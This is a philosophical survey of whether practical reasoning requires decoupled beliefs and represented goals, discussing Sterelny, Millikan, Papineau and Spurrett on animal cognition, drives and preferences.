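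The argument from practical reasoning doesn't require as much as this. When button 3 stops giving coffee, the creature can replace "coffee" with "heat" in its store without representing that button 3 does not give coffee. It needs sensitivity to contradiction only if it is to correct its store without pressing anything, for instance when two other creatures tell it different things about button 3. So a creature could reason about means even if it could test its concepts only in practice. Millikan seems to agree, since she suspects that humans and other animals differ in their practical reasoning only in degree, though very considerably. She thinks they differ in kind in what information they can grasp and use in that reasoning.

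Millikan (2025), in *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, goes further and suggests that animals may only know *how* to do things, and never *that* anything is the case. A person going downstairs lets the look of the steps guide her feet without making any judgement about them, and a chimpanzee living in the house could find its way to a snack in the refrigerator in the same way. Both respond to what the psychologist J. J. Gibson called affordances, the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer. Millikan hypothesizes that humans also began to collect "dead facts", which have no known practical use when people learn them. The facts about music are dead facts for the creature in the ten rooms until it begins to like music. If the creature never collected dead facts, it could still choose among means to its present goals, but it would have to go back to the buttons for each new goal.

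Her evidence for this is thin. She relies on Herbert Terrace, who spent three years trying to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and concluded that apes sign only to obtain rewards, never to share information. But this is evidence about what apes communicate, and an ape might know many facts without wanting to share them. Terrace himself attributes the difference between apes and humans to the social and cooperative nature of humans. In the 2014 essay she also points out that experiments on animal learning always use rewards, but such experiments cannot show what animals learn without a reward.

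Springle, in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*, objects that other animals also explore, and learn how to find things they might need. She adds that supposedly dead facts are useful in human inquiry. Millikan answers neither objection in *Reply to Alison Springle*, but she says she is no longer sure of any argument that declarative thought requires language, which removes one reason for confining it to humans.

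Springle also recalls a 2006 essay in which Millikan compares practical reasoning to the search for a proof. The reasoner starts with something she wants and uses trial and error in her head to find a way of getting it. Millikan speculated that some animals can do this within perception, using only the affordances they perceive. If so, premise 4 faces some difficulty, because her 1995 paper classed perceptions of affordances as pushmi-pullyu states, which show both how things are arranged and what the animal can do about it. A cat that looks from one ledge to another, rejects one route to a high shelf and settles on a different one seems to reason with states that describe and direct at once.

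The best reply is that the cat is holding back the directive side of its percept. It perceives the ledge as something to jump on, but it doesn't jump, and it treats the ledge as a step towards something else. A percept that can be used in this way already serves part of the function of the belief "If I jump there, I can reach the shelf". Premise 4 is therefore most secure for states that produce their response as soon as the animal's hunger or fear permits. It is less secure for percepts that an animal can consider and reject, for which decoupling may be a matter of degree.

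### Modelling outcomes as the essence of agency

A recent definition of agency gives beliefs about outcomes an even larger role. Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, draws on computational neuroscience to propose that the essential property of agents, natural or artificial, is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. This means that an agent can represent what would happen if it did various things, including things it never does. He calls this property "super-explanatory", which means roughly that it explains the other features that agents have in common.

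The definition makes something very like premise 2 a condition for being an agent. By this definition, the creature with the store is an agent but the creature with the table is not, because the table's entries link rooms and goals to buttons and contain no outcomes. The argument from practical reasoning makes a weaker claim, since it allows for agents that act purposively without reasoning about means, as Butterfill's infants and rats may do.

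Defining agency in this way does not prove the thesis, because someone else could define it differently. The definition deserves support to the extent that modelling outcomes explains the rest of what agents do. The ten-room example gives it some support, since a single store of outcomes explains both why the creature adjusts all its choices after the rewiring and why it can pursue a new goal at once. But the creature can pursue a new goal at once only because it keeps its record of outcomes separate from its list of goals, and the definition does not mention goals. A system that modelled the outcomes of its actions to pursue one built-in goal that it could never change would still count as an agent.

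## What makes a belief decoupled, and why decoupling would evolve

The creature that stores facts about outcomes can take up a new goal at once because none of those facts is tied to an old goal. It is harder to tell whether a real animal stores facts this way, since we see only its behavior, which may have several explanations. In *Thought in a Hostile World*, Sterelny starts with something far simpler than a belief and builds up to decoupled beliefs in stages, asking at each stage what an animal would gain by going further.

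### From one cue to many uses

Sterelny begins with what he calls a *detection system*, which produces one kind of response to one signal. A cockroach, for example, runs when its hair cells detect the gust of air that a striking toad pushes ahead of it. It would run in the same way from a person swinging a magazine. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, points out that the main benefit of such a system is that it takes few resources to build and run. He doubts that any real animal is quite so simple, and treats the detection system as a useful idealisation.

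The drawback is that any animal that can produce the signal can trigger the response. Some fireflies find mates by approaching the flash pattern of their species, and predators lure them by flashing the same pattern. Some ants recognise intruders by the absence of certain chemical signals, so a parasitic beetle that mimics the signals can live among them. It also mimics the gestures that get ants to hand over food.

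An animal is harder to fool if it relies on several cues, because it can use the others if one fails or another animal corrupts it. Sterelny calls this *robust tracking*, and Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, compares it to demanding better evidence before acting. For example, cuckoos lay eggs in the nests of reed warblers. A warbler decides whether to reject an egg based on the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. But the warbler uses all this evidence only to make a single decision about the egg, so its state is still coupled.

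The other improvement is a wider range of possible responses. An animal that registers a predator might flee, approach it, or carry on with what it was doing while keeping a closer watch. Sterelny calls this range *response breadth*.

The last stage is the decoupled representation, which Sterelny defines as lacking the "function of controlling particular behaviors". He calls such representations belief-like. On Spurrett's reading, they arise when an animal combines robust tracking with response breadth.

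Sterelny's larger aim is to find out how much of everyday psychology, which explains people's actions by their beliefs and desires, is true. He thinks it implies at least that people have decoupled representations and representations of their goals. Stich (2004), in *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, finds this puzzling, because as far as he knows no critic of everyday psychology has denied that people have such states. He adds that nobody before Sterelny had clearly distinguished decoupled representations from representations that control particular behaviours. That seems generous to Sterelny, since Millikan had written in 1995 about descriptions that are not also directives. But Stich is right that the distinction needed an evolutionary explanation and that Sterelny was trying to supply one.

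### Whether broad response is enough

Sterelny also writes that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response". This does not obviously fit his definition, which concerns what a state is *for*, not how many behaviours it leads to. Richard Chappell, who quotes the remark in *Decoupled Representation*, argues that decoupling and breadth of response can each occur without the other.

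An animal might choose among many responses by relying on immediate stimuli that each have one use. A lizard with a dozen escape routes, for example, might take whichever one leads directly away from the shadow overhead. It doesn't need a state that records the presence of a hawk and could also serve other purposes. Another animal might use long-term memory and decoupled representations to choose between only two options. A bird deciding whether to leave a valley might draw on what it remembers about the food, hawks and rival birds there. Each memory could count towards staying or leaving, depending on what else the bird knew.

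Chappell also separates robust tracking from decoupling. Sterelny grants that an animal could in principle form a decoupled representation from a single cue, but he thinks this is unlikely to evolve because single cues are relatively unreliable and a state that guides many different actions has to be reliable. Chappell concludes that the three features probably do tend to occur together, but as a result of evolution rather than by definition.

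Sterelny could reply to the lizard case that breadth counts only when one representation contributes to all the responses. He could also say that the bird's memories have a broad range of uses over its life, even if this decision offers only two. But then he is counting the uses that a memory *could* have, and he needs to explain what makes a use possible without assuming that the memory is decoupled.

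A second objection is that apparent response breadth may be an illusion. Sterelny's first example of such breadth is a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle and may hide, get ready to fight, or merely become more alert. In a footnote, he credits Matteo Mameli and Peter Godfrey-Smith with a different interpretation, which Papineau spells out. The monkey may have one state for an eagle about to strike, another for one in the middle distance, and another for one far away, each tied to a single response. If so, the monkey perceives more finely than we had supposed, but each of its states is as tightly coupled as the ant's.

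We can repeat this move without limit. The description of the monkey's state can include whatever explains why the monkey hid on Monday and only looked up on Tuesday. If it matters whether an infant is nearby, we add a state for "eagle far away, infant near". With five such circumstances, each of which either holds or doesn't, one flexible state becomes 2^5 = 32 rigid ones.

Sterelny answers that the representation of a martial eagle *as such* is still decoupled, since it is not tied to any one of the three responses. That is a good answer if the monkey has such a representation, but a monkey with three separate detectors, one for each distance, would lack it and might still behave towards eagles in exactly the same way.

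Learning could help tell these two monkeys apart. Suppose a monkey finds out at close range that one eagle, with a damaged wing, is harmless. If it then ignores that eagle at every distance, some common state probably contributes to all three responses. If it has to learn this again at each distance, it probably has three detectors.

### Papineau's test

Papineau accepts Sterelny's answer but prefers to ask whether one representation leads to different responses when combined with different motivational states. He defines motivational states as those whose function is to produce a definite effect, such as food or warmth. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree may shelter in its shade when it wants to cool down and climb it when it is hungry. The sight of the tree gives the animal information about its circumstances, and so about which response would satisfy its current motive, but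 does not have the function of producing any particular effect itself.

This test rules out explaining the difference in behavior by positing ever more specific states. However finely we describe what the animal sees, for instance as a tree that is near, in fruit and free of snakes, the same state leads to climbing in one case and to resting in the other.

Papineau's test is also harder to pass than Sterelny's. An animal can learn to do one thing when it sees a fruit tree far away and another when it sees one nearby, using simple links from stimulus to response that don't depend on what it wants. As Papineau notes, such an animal arguably already has response breadth. But it would do the same things whether it was hungry or hot, so it fails his test.

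An animal might seem to pass the test without having a decoupled state. If it uses a tree for both shade and fruit, it may be responding to different features of the tree, sheltering when it sees shadow and climbing when it sees fruit. It would then have two coupled states. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to show that the same representation guides both behaviors.

Hunger could instead be just another thing the animal detects, so that the animal has a rigid response to "tree, and I am hungry". Papineau's definition excludes this, because hunger has the function of causing eating and the sight of the tree does not. But the earlier discussion of thirst suggested that a motive may also represent the state of the body. If so, the boundary between motives and detected facts is less sharp than the test requires.

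The two disagree about how common decoupling is because they use different tests for it. Sterelny considers whether animals' knowledge of places and causes might be decoupled, but finds no clear evidence that it supports a broad range of behaviour. He conjectures that decoupling in the great apes began when they started to track what other apes know and want. This conjecture is hard to reconcile with his example of the vervets.

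### A table that passes the test

Papineau's example of a learned decoupled representation is a rat that hears a bell. If it is hungry it presses a lever, and if it is thirsty it pulls a chain. He takes such a rat to have registered which outcome each response produces. But a table with two entries would produce the same behaviour:

- bell, hungry: press the lever
- bell, thirsty: pull the chain

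This table of responses, like the one in the ten-room world, contains no belief about outcomes, but the rat's representation of the bell still passes the test.

The same problem affects Papineau's argument that Sterelny should credit rats with decoupled representations. Sterelny explains well-known experiments on rats by supposing that they have many specific drives and that their learned responses depend on which drives are active. Papineau approves of this explanation and infers that the rats' representations are decoupled. But an animal whose responses depend only on the situation and the active drive could be using this kind of table.

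The test is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a *particular* belief, such as the belief that there is a tree ahead, is independent of any one action. We can apply the same test to find out whether an animal also has the explicit causal beliefs that practical reasoning requires. Suppose an animal has learned, by climbing trees for fruit, that climbing takes it off the ground. If a wild dog chases it for the first time and it climbs a tree to escape, it has used what it knows about climbing to serve a new motive. An animal with the table has no entry for "tree, chased by a dog" and will have to learn what to do by trial and error. Experiments that change the value of a reward after training apply a version of this stronger test.

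Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, proposes a different minimum, which is that a belief must be able to play a part in an animal's thinking when the thing that normally triggers it is absent. He considers an animal that ranks its available actions by its situation and its needs, with no model of the world. He thinks the states by which it recognises its situation do not count as even rudimentary beliefs, because they do not meet this requirement. Counting every act of discrimination as a belief would make the notion trivial.

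This is close to requiring what the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors calls a *detached* representation, one that stands for something neither present nor triggered by a recent situation. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, a paper on whether representations have to be decoupled, notes that a representation can be decoupled without being detached. For example, an animal can use the sight of the fruit tree to find food or shade, but the sight disappears when the animal looks away.

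Practical reasoning does not seem to require every belief to be detached. An animal could reason about how to use a tree it can see. But when it decides to climb, the result it represents, such as being out of the dog's reach, has not happened yet. A belief about outcomes therefore has to represent something absent, even if the animal forgets the tree as soon as it walks past.

### From great apes to all animals

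Christensen (2010) gives the most thorough criticism of Sterelny's account in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*. His two main objections are that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, does not capture what is belief-like about beliefs, and that decoupled representation, properly understood, occurs throughout the multicellular animals. He still thinks some of Sterelny's key ideas are right or nearly right, and he suggests ways to modify and extend them.

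The rat's table gives one reason to accept the first objection. A state can be free of any particular action and still not enable an animal to work out what to do. The title of an earlier research project of Christensen's, *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility*, indicates that he looked for the missing element in models. A model represents how things depend on one another, not just what is present.

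The second objection depends heavily on what kind of change in behaviour we require for decoupling. Spurrett describes, for another purpose, the giant sea slug, which eats almost any animal matter it comes across, including the eggs of other sea slugs. While laying its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it does not eat them. It may register food in the same way at both times and yet eat only at one of them. If that were enough for decoupling, decoupling would indeed be nearly everywhere. But the hormone only switches a response off. Unlike the animal under the fruit tree, the slug does not use what it registers to work out how to achieve some other end, so it fails a strict reading of Papineau's test.

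In his thesis, Walmsley (2022) defends the part of Sterelny's account that deals with animals. He responds to two criticisms based on empirical research, and denies that the research calls for a major revision. He takes Christensen to argue that Sterelny's most complex kind of control evolved as early as the nervous system itself. Akins and Pollon argue that Sterelny's simplest kind of control cannot explain much of even the most basic behaviour. Walmsley concedes that Sterelny says little about how an animal lineage gets from simple control to complex control, and that much behaviour involves continuous coordination, in which it is not always clear where input ends and output begins.

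The second concession matters because Sterelny's stages treat registering something and responding to it as separate steps, each of which evolution can improve without the other. An animal that steers towards food by constantly adjusting to what it senses does not fit this division neatly, because each movement changes what it senses next. Walmsley adds this coordination of sensing and movement to Sterelny's account rather than rejecting the account because of it.

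Sterelny, Papineau and Christensen put the origin of decoupling anywhere from the great apes to the first animals with nervous systems. They disagree mostly about what "decoupling" should mean, since a sea slug behaves the same way whichever of them is right. The thesis that practical reasoning needs decoupled beliefs could be true on any of these definitions. On the broader definitions, nearly all animals would meet the requirement, so we could learn little from it about which animals reason. Beliefs about outcomes would then be what distinguishes some animals from the rest.

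### Why a hostile world might favour belief

Sterelny's explanation of how decoupling evolved builds on Godfrey-Smith's *environmental complexity thesis* (1996), the idea that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with the complexity of its environment. Complexity here means variety that affects the organism. For an animal unaffected by the differences between mosses, a forest with forty kinds of moss is no more complex than a forest with one.

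Sterelny also classifies environments by the information they offer. In a *transparent* environment, what an animal can sense corresponds simply and reliably to what matters to it, so a detection system works well. In a *translucent* environment, the correspondence is complex, so the same cue may come from things that matter in different ways. Sterelny calls an environment *hostile* when it is translucent because other organisms, such as camouflaged predators, gain by misleading the animal.

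Animals in hostile environments will not necessarily evolve beliefs. Spurrett emphasises that selection will favour more discriminating control only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and suitable variations are available. Browne observes that most species that have ever lived have done well without much intelligence.

The environmental complexity thesis also covers far more than belief. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Godfrey-Smith points out that it does not depend on any particular theory of how the cognitive machinery works. *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) applies it to bacteria and proposes using their genomes to identify species likely to show complex behaviour. Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, suggest that the thesis may be less suited to explaining how animal bodies came to be organised.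 So even if the thesis is correct, we need a further reason to expect decoupled beliefs in particular.

Hostility alone explains why a warbler would use five cues instead of one, but not why decoupling would evolve, because the warbler can use all five cues to make a single decision. Cheats do exploit simple detectors, as the fireflies and ants show, but these cases don't show that any lineage escaped cheats by separating its beliefs from its actions.

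Hostility may favor decoupled beliefs because it makes good information harder to get, which gives an animal a reason to put each piece of information to several uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey uses 10 units of energy a day to track eagles accurately, and that this saves 3 units for each kind of decision it improves, such as where to feed or when to call the infants back. Tracking eagles accurately is then worthwhile if one representation can improve four kinds of decision, but not if it improves only one. The argument works only if the same fact bears on several decisions.

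### What the models establish

Biologists have a formal theory of when responding to a cue is better than ignoring it. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) applies this theory to a jellyfish that can flee or drift. A jellyfish that ignores all cues does best to swim hard all the time, which protects it from predators but wastes energy when there are none. A jellyfish with a sensor can rest when it detects no predator, but it will sometimes miss one.

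They define complexity as a ratio. It compares what a jellyfish stands to lose by fleeing needlessly with what it stands to lose by missing predators, taking into account how often predators are present. When the ratio is near 1, both errors matter about equally. When it is near 0, missing a predator is much worse. The jellyfish with the sensor has the advantage when

complexity × (share of safe moments in which it rests) − (share of predators it misses) > cost of the sensor,

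with the cost measured on the same scale. Suppose a poor sensor lets a jellyfish rest in 60% of safe moments and miss 30% of predators. If complexity is 0.86, the left side is about 0.22, and the sensor is worth having if it costs less than that. If predators become deadlier and complexity falls to 0.43, the left side is about −0.04, and the jellyfish would do better without the sensor even if it were free. A sensor that lets it rest in 90% of safe moments and miss 10% of predators would still be worth having, since the left side would be about 0.29.

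Complexity therefore favours the use of information, as Godfrey-Smith's thesis implies, but the effect also depends on a population's history. In the model, when predators become deadlier, populations that already have good sensors improve them, while populations with poor ones lose them. These results are proofs about a model, and are more precise than anything in Sterelny's account. But the jellyfish in the model has only a detection system. Turner and colleagues leave out changes in the animal's internal state and the trade-offs of using one system for several tasks, and a model of decoupling would need both. Their paper, *Complex brains allow functioning in a complex environment by using information* (2025), concludes that a complex environment selects for a complex brain, which leaves open whether such a brain contains anything like beliefs.

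Another formal result concerns how accurate a general store of facts must be. Sterelny argues that natural selection can favour a coupled detector that makes more errors over one that makes fewer, as long as the extra errors do little harm. Suppose that missing a predator does an animal 10 units of harm and fleeing from nothing does 1. One detector misses 10% of predators and gives a false alarm on 5% of safe occasions, while a more sensitive one misses 5% and gives a false alarm on 20%.

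| | Total cost, predators on 100 of 200 occasions | Total cost, predators on 100 of 10,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady detector | 105 | 595 |
| Jumpy detector | 70 | 2,030 |

In the first column, the jumpy detector makes 25 errors and the steady detector makes 15, but the jumpy one is still better, as Sterelny says. In the second column, the jumpy detector is much worse, although each error does as much harm as before. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* makes the general criticism that Sterelny considers how much harm errors do but neglects how often predators appear.

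Sterelny then claims that a decoupled state has to be accurate all round, because no type of error is minor for every use. If an animal wrongly believes that there is a leopard at the waterhole, the error does little harm when it makes the animal take a longer way home, but great harm when it keeps the animal from drinking in a drought. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* supports this claim, but only under certain assumptions about how the mechanism evolves and what counts as reliability. The assumption about reliability limits this support. A detector is clearly more reliable than another if it makes fewer errors of one type and no more of the other, but this test cannot rank the two detectors in the table.

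### The price of a general store

Using representations to make decisions has drawbacks besides the problem of accuracy. In a summary of his 2018 book *Efficient Cognition*, the philosopher Armin Schulz notes that it tends to be slower than reacting directly to what one perceives, and takes more attention and concentration. In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, he argues that it can still be more efficient overall, because an animal that only reacts needs a separate link to behaviour for each of the many ways the same situation can look.

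Schulz's example is an ape that has to decide whether to join a coalition. Suppose ten kinds of coalition are worth joining, and their members can make an offer with any of five gestures. An ape that only reacts needs 10 × 5 = 50 links from what it perceives to joining. An ape that first represents "this is a good coalition" and "they are making me an offer" needs ten links to the first representation, five to the second, and one from the two together to joining, or 16 in all. It also has less to relearn when the membership of the group changes. Schulz expects such representations to evolve where the right response depends on many perceptions, where the animal can work out that response fairly easily, and where circumstances change often.

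This plausibly explains why animals would group their perceptions, but it doesn't yet explain decoupling. The ape's representation of an offer from a good coalition leads only to joining, so a coupled state could save just as many links. In the ten-room world, by contrast, the saving came from using the same facts for several goals.

Schulz also holds that representations evolved because they let animals do the same things better, not because they made new things possible. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding questioned this in a comment, suggesting that an animal could not make some decisions at all without representing its options. Schulz partly agreed. If an animal can represent that A causes both B and C, it can see at once that it should bring about A, not C, to get B. But he thought an animal without such representations could come close to this if it learned quickly enough which action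 works.

All these arguments describe conditions under which decoupling would be advantageous. It is much harder to find out whether those conditions explain what happened in any actual lineage. The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote in 1990 that we know essentially nothing about how human cognition evolved and may never know much. Browne, who quotes him, considers this too pessimistic, given Sterelny's work. Sterelny's account is more than a story, because we can state its conditional claims exactly and find some of them mistaken, as the treatment of errors shows. But no argument reported here establishes that hostility led our ancestors to decoupled beliefs.

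The stages also may not have come in Sterelny's order. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) notes that evolution branches, though it is tempting to think of cognitive evolution as a line from one stage to the next. He still asks whether some important inventions might fall into a natural order. Since robust tracking, response breadth and decoupling can occur separately, different lineages could have acquired them in different orders, or one without the others.

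Decoupling has another drawback because, as Millikan pointed out, facts are useless without goals. Spurrett makes a similar point against the idea that beliefs could have evolved before desires. An animal that represented the world in detail but couldn't rank its options would bear the full burden of its beliefs and get no benefit from them.

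## Whether goals must be represented too

A store of facts helps an animal only if something ranks its options, but the ranking could come from something much simpler than a belief. Richard Chappell's post *Drives and Preferences* (2005) follows Sterelny in separating two kinds of motivating state. A *drive*, such as hunger or lust, is an urge to act that represents nothing. The itch that makes a dog scratch may be a drive. A *preference* represents a state of affairs that the animal aims to bring about. Someone who wants a new roof has a preference, because her desire specifies what would satisfy it.

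The argument from practical reasoning assumed that the reasoner has a desire *for* something. The creature with the store of outcomes, for instance, has a list of its goals. If bare drives could replace that list, practical reasoning would need decoupled beliefs but no represented goals.

### Reasoning from a drive

Chappell doubts that drives alone could supply the goals for practical reasoning. He argues that to reason about how to satisfy its hunger, an animal has to represent that goal, since otherwise it could not relate its beliefs about possible outcomes to what it wants. He quotes Sterelny's remark that we digest, breathe and vary our heart rate without any cognitive representation of the needs these activities serve. Eating is different because we can change how we eat to suit other goals, for example by skipping lunch to catch a train. Chappell suggests that we then act on a representation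 of our hunger rather than on the hunger itself. This suggestion is tentative and depends partly on what he means by a drive. If drives by definition produce automatic action, no drive could motivate an action that the animal had thought about.

But a drive might also guide reasoning without a separate representation of the goal. A thirsty animal at a fork in a path, for example, can picture where each branch leads. The thought of the stream on the left attracts it and the thought of bare rock on the right does not, so it goes left. Its belief about the left-hand path already represents the stream, so it needs no second representation of the stream as a goal. Spurrett describes means-end reasoning in much this way, as simulating the results of actions and evaluating them with the same sensitivity to reward that the animal has when it actually encounters those results.

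If this is possible, practical reasoning doesn't require a separate list of goals. It still requires more than a drive that makes the animal restless, because restlessness alone wouldn't help it choose a path. The animal's thirst has to respond to the thought of water and not to the thought of rock.

A commenter on *Drives and Preferences* offered a possible counterexample. California authorities advise hikers to hang their food in a bag from a high branch, and the commenter said that bears have learned to look for the ropes and climb the trees. This took less than a human lifetime, arguably too little for natural selection. The commenter argued that we would call this planning in humans, yet the bears might do it without representing any goal. Chappell replied that he could not see how to explain the behavior without a represented goal, since the bears' information must connect with their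 motivation somehow.

The story supports neither very strongly. The commenter gives no source and does not describe how the bears learned. A bear that once found food in a roped tree by luck could have come to find ropes attractive, much as a dog comes to approach the sound of a bell. Hunger and the sight of a rope would then send it up the tree without any plan. A bear that fell ill from hikers' food elsewhere and then ignored the next rope it saw would be stronger evidence.

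### Sterelny's four marks of preference

Sterelny thinks that preferences differ from drives in four ways. Papineau examines each and denies that any of them marks a clear boundary.

According to Sterelny, preferences free motivation from immediate reward. Drinking when thirsty brings a pleasant sensation at once, but a desire to read *Middlemarch* again seems to have no such sensation attached. Papineau answers that a desire without any link to feeling would not move anyone. He cites Elliott, a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliott had lost the ability to react emotionally to real or imagined situations, and he could think about an everyday choice for up to half an hour without reaching a decision. One patient can't settle the matter, but the case fits the picture of the animal at the fork. Elliott could still consider his options, but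 he seems to have lost whatever makes one option more attractive than another.

Preferences can also aim at changes in the outside world, such as a new roof, whereas Sterelny takes drives to register internal quantities like blood sugar. Chappell reports a related argument by Sterelny about social status in primates. An ape might gain status by grooming an ally or by facing down a rival. The different ways of gaining status share no simple pattern of sensation, so an ape that pursues it has to represent something more abstract. Papineau replies that even basic drives can have external targets. The target of the male sex drive is fertilising eggs, not lowering the hormones that switch the drive on and off. Body temperature, however, is plausibly both the target of temperature control and what switches it on and off.

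This reply shows that a drive can have the *function* of changing the outside world, but not that the drive represents the change. A heart has the function of supplying the body with oxygen, but nobody thinks it represents oxygen. Papineau therefore needs an account of when a motivating state represents what it is for.

He can more easily answer the claim that only preferences allow an animal to learn new wants. Animals come to value a landmark on the way to food, and the landmark can then serve as a reward for learning other behaviour even when no food follows, although it stops working as a reward if the food never comes again. Many birds and mammals learn in this way, including many to which Sterelny would not attribute preferences.

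The last mark is the ability to rank wants. Sterelny thinks that the strongest drive controls behaviour and the others have no influence, while an animal with preferences can act on one and adjust its behaviour to suit another. Chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries while mating, which suggests that they want both to mate and to avoid detection. Sparrows call others to join them before feeding at a risky site. Chappell wasn't sure why drives could not be balanced like this, and suspected that Sterelny was simply stipulating that they can't be. Papineau expects all animals to act on several motives at once whenever they can. If a bird can eat and watch for hawks at the same time, it needs no way of choosing between hunger and fear. If the two motives call for incompatible behaviour, he sees no alternative to acting on the stronger one.

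An animal could instead weigh its motives against each other. Suppose that a hungry, frightened bird can feed in an open field full of seed, hide in a thicket with no food, or go to a hedge that offers some food and some cover. The field would best satisfy its hunger, and the thicket would best relieve its fear. The hedge may be the best choice overall, but an animal that always obeyed its strongest drive would never choose it. Sterelny is therefore right that weighing motives is an advance on letting one win, though he has not shown that weighing requires the animal to represent goals.

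Papineau concludes that apes, and humans especially, have a wider range of wants than seagulls, but the same kind of motivation. Any animal that learns new wants can come to value whatever it can recognise, and humans can recognise and represent more. For example, someone can want to reread *Middlemarch* because she can represent the book. On this view, the evolution of beliefs explains most of the difference between our desires and a seagull's.

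### Are drives enough?

Sterelny has another reason for thinking that most animals manage with drives. Hostile organisms make the outside world hard to interpret, but the parts of a single body share evolutionary interests and gain nothing by misleading one another. He expects natural selection to have made the body's signals of its needs clear and reliable, so that thirst can simply make an animal drink. When two drives conflict, a built-in hierarchy can determine which takes priority. Sterelny therefore asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead of on sensations of thirst.

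Spurrett replies that signals can be hard to read even when no one is lying. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body. On the human face, cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. An overall estimate of temperature therefore has to combine many different signals. In later work, Spurrett also points out that the genes in one body do not always have the same interests.

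His stronger objection is that an animal with perfect knowledge of its needs might still not know what to do, just as chess players can see the whole board and still find it hard to choose a move. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty one can drink, or it can eat, since almost all food contains water. Each option takes a different amount of time and energy and carries a different risk of meeting a predator.

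### Values on a single scale

In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) builds on these difficulties to argue that preferences give animals an evolutionary advantage. He uses "preference" to mean a state that represents the expected value of an action or situation, given the animal's current needs. He argues that such states help an animal use its body efficiently.

The problem arises because animals use the same body parts for many purposes. In a later paper, Spurrett imagines a creature built like a Swiss Army knife, with one appendage for drinking, another for scratching and so on. It would be enormous, and most of its parts would be idle most of the time. A dog, by contrast, uses the same leg to walk and to scratch. It can't do both at once, so something has to determine which comes first. An animal's activities also compete for limited time and energy.

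Suppose a bird has four hours of daylight to divide between feeding and building a nest, and each extra hour of either activity is worth less than the one before. A single scale helps the bird divide its time.

| | First hour | Second hour | Third hour | Fourth hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Building | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A bird that can compare these values spends each hour on whichever activity is worth more next. It feeds for two hours and builds for two, for a total of 8 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 23. If the bird instead has a fixed hierarchy that puts food first as long as more food has any value, it feeds all day and gets 16. With the opposite hierarchy, it builds all day and gets 14. Spurrett objects that strict hierarchies miss such trade-offs, because they put any amount of one good, however small, ahead of any amount of another.

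If a hawk settles near the feeding ground and the danger lowers the value of each hour there by 4, the best plan changes to one hour of feeding and three of building, worth 17. The bird can subtract danger from food only if it values both on the same scale. That scale can't be calories, because an animal may be short of water, time or safety rather than food.

The example assumes that the values are already available, but producing them takes resources, so Spurrett expects selection to favour preferences only when their benefits outweigh the resources they use. Real preferences should also cover only some of an animal's choices. An animal may compare foods carefully but switch from feeding to fleeing as soon as danger passes a threshold, without comparing anything.

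There is some direct evidence of values in brains. In experiments that Spurrett describes, Platt and Glimcher (1999) trained monkeys to choose between targets by moving their eyes, and rewarded them with juice. Before each movement, activity in the brain area that maps possible eye movements varied with how much juice the monkey could expect. Shizgal and Conover (1996) found that rats could trade sugar solution against electrical stimulation of the brain, and inferred that orderly choice requires a common scale. Spurrett claims only that a common scale is one good way to make such choices.

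### Where Spurrett parts from Sterelny

Spurrett and Sterelny disagree less about animals than their wording suggests. In his blog post *Important Sources* (2013), Spurrett is puzzled that Sterelny makes preference depend on representing the external world, when many theories of desire explain it through action, pleasure or learning. He also finds surprisingly little in Sterelny about what the economist Lionel Robbins called "scarce means which have alternative uses". Spurrett thinks the core of the everyday notion of desire is strength of motivation. When people can't do two things at once, they do the one they want more.

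Spurrett therefore attributes preferences to many animals, including some insects, while Sterelny confines them to primates and perhaps a few others. Spurrett allows that if Sterelny's drives represent how urgent a need is, they do roughly the same job as what he calls preferences. In a review of Sterelny's *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, Sneddon (2001) reports that Sterelny himself linked preferences to the number of responses available. Motivation becomes more flexible and preference-driven as animals acquire more ways of responding to a situation, which is close to Spurrett's argument.

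A value is still not a goal. The creature with the table of responses could attach a number to each button, such as 8 for button 3 when it is in the kitchen and wants coffee, and press the button with the highest number. It would then have preferences in Spurrett's sense, but the number would not represent the fact that the button produces coffee. Spurrett accepts this. He argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs, and cites computer programs that learn to rank actions by expected reward without any model of their surroundings. His argument therefore explains why an animal would weigh its options, but not why it would represent what it is trying to achieve.

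### When a motive represents its goal

A more basic problem is whether the activity in the monkeys' brains represents anything at all. It varies with expected juice and helps to cause an eye movement, but many things cause movements without representing anything. The philosopher William Ramsey (2007) posed the general problem as the Job Description Challenge, which is to explain what a state has to *do* inside a system to count as a representation. This is separate from explaining what gives the state its content. Ramsey warned against answers that count too many things as representations. The immune system, for instance, responds reliably to infections, but we would not say that it has the role of representing them.

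Ward (2026) extends the challenge to imperative states in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. Her counterpart to Ramsey's over-generous case is the *trigger*, a state that reliably brings about one particular behaviour. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but the firing is not a command to contract. Similarly, the heart makes the blood distribute oxygen without issuing a command. A good account of imperative representation has to exclude the heart but include ordinary examples such as blueprints, furniture instructions, and the painted footprints that show people where to stand in an airport scanner.

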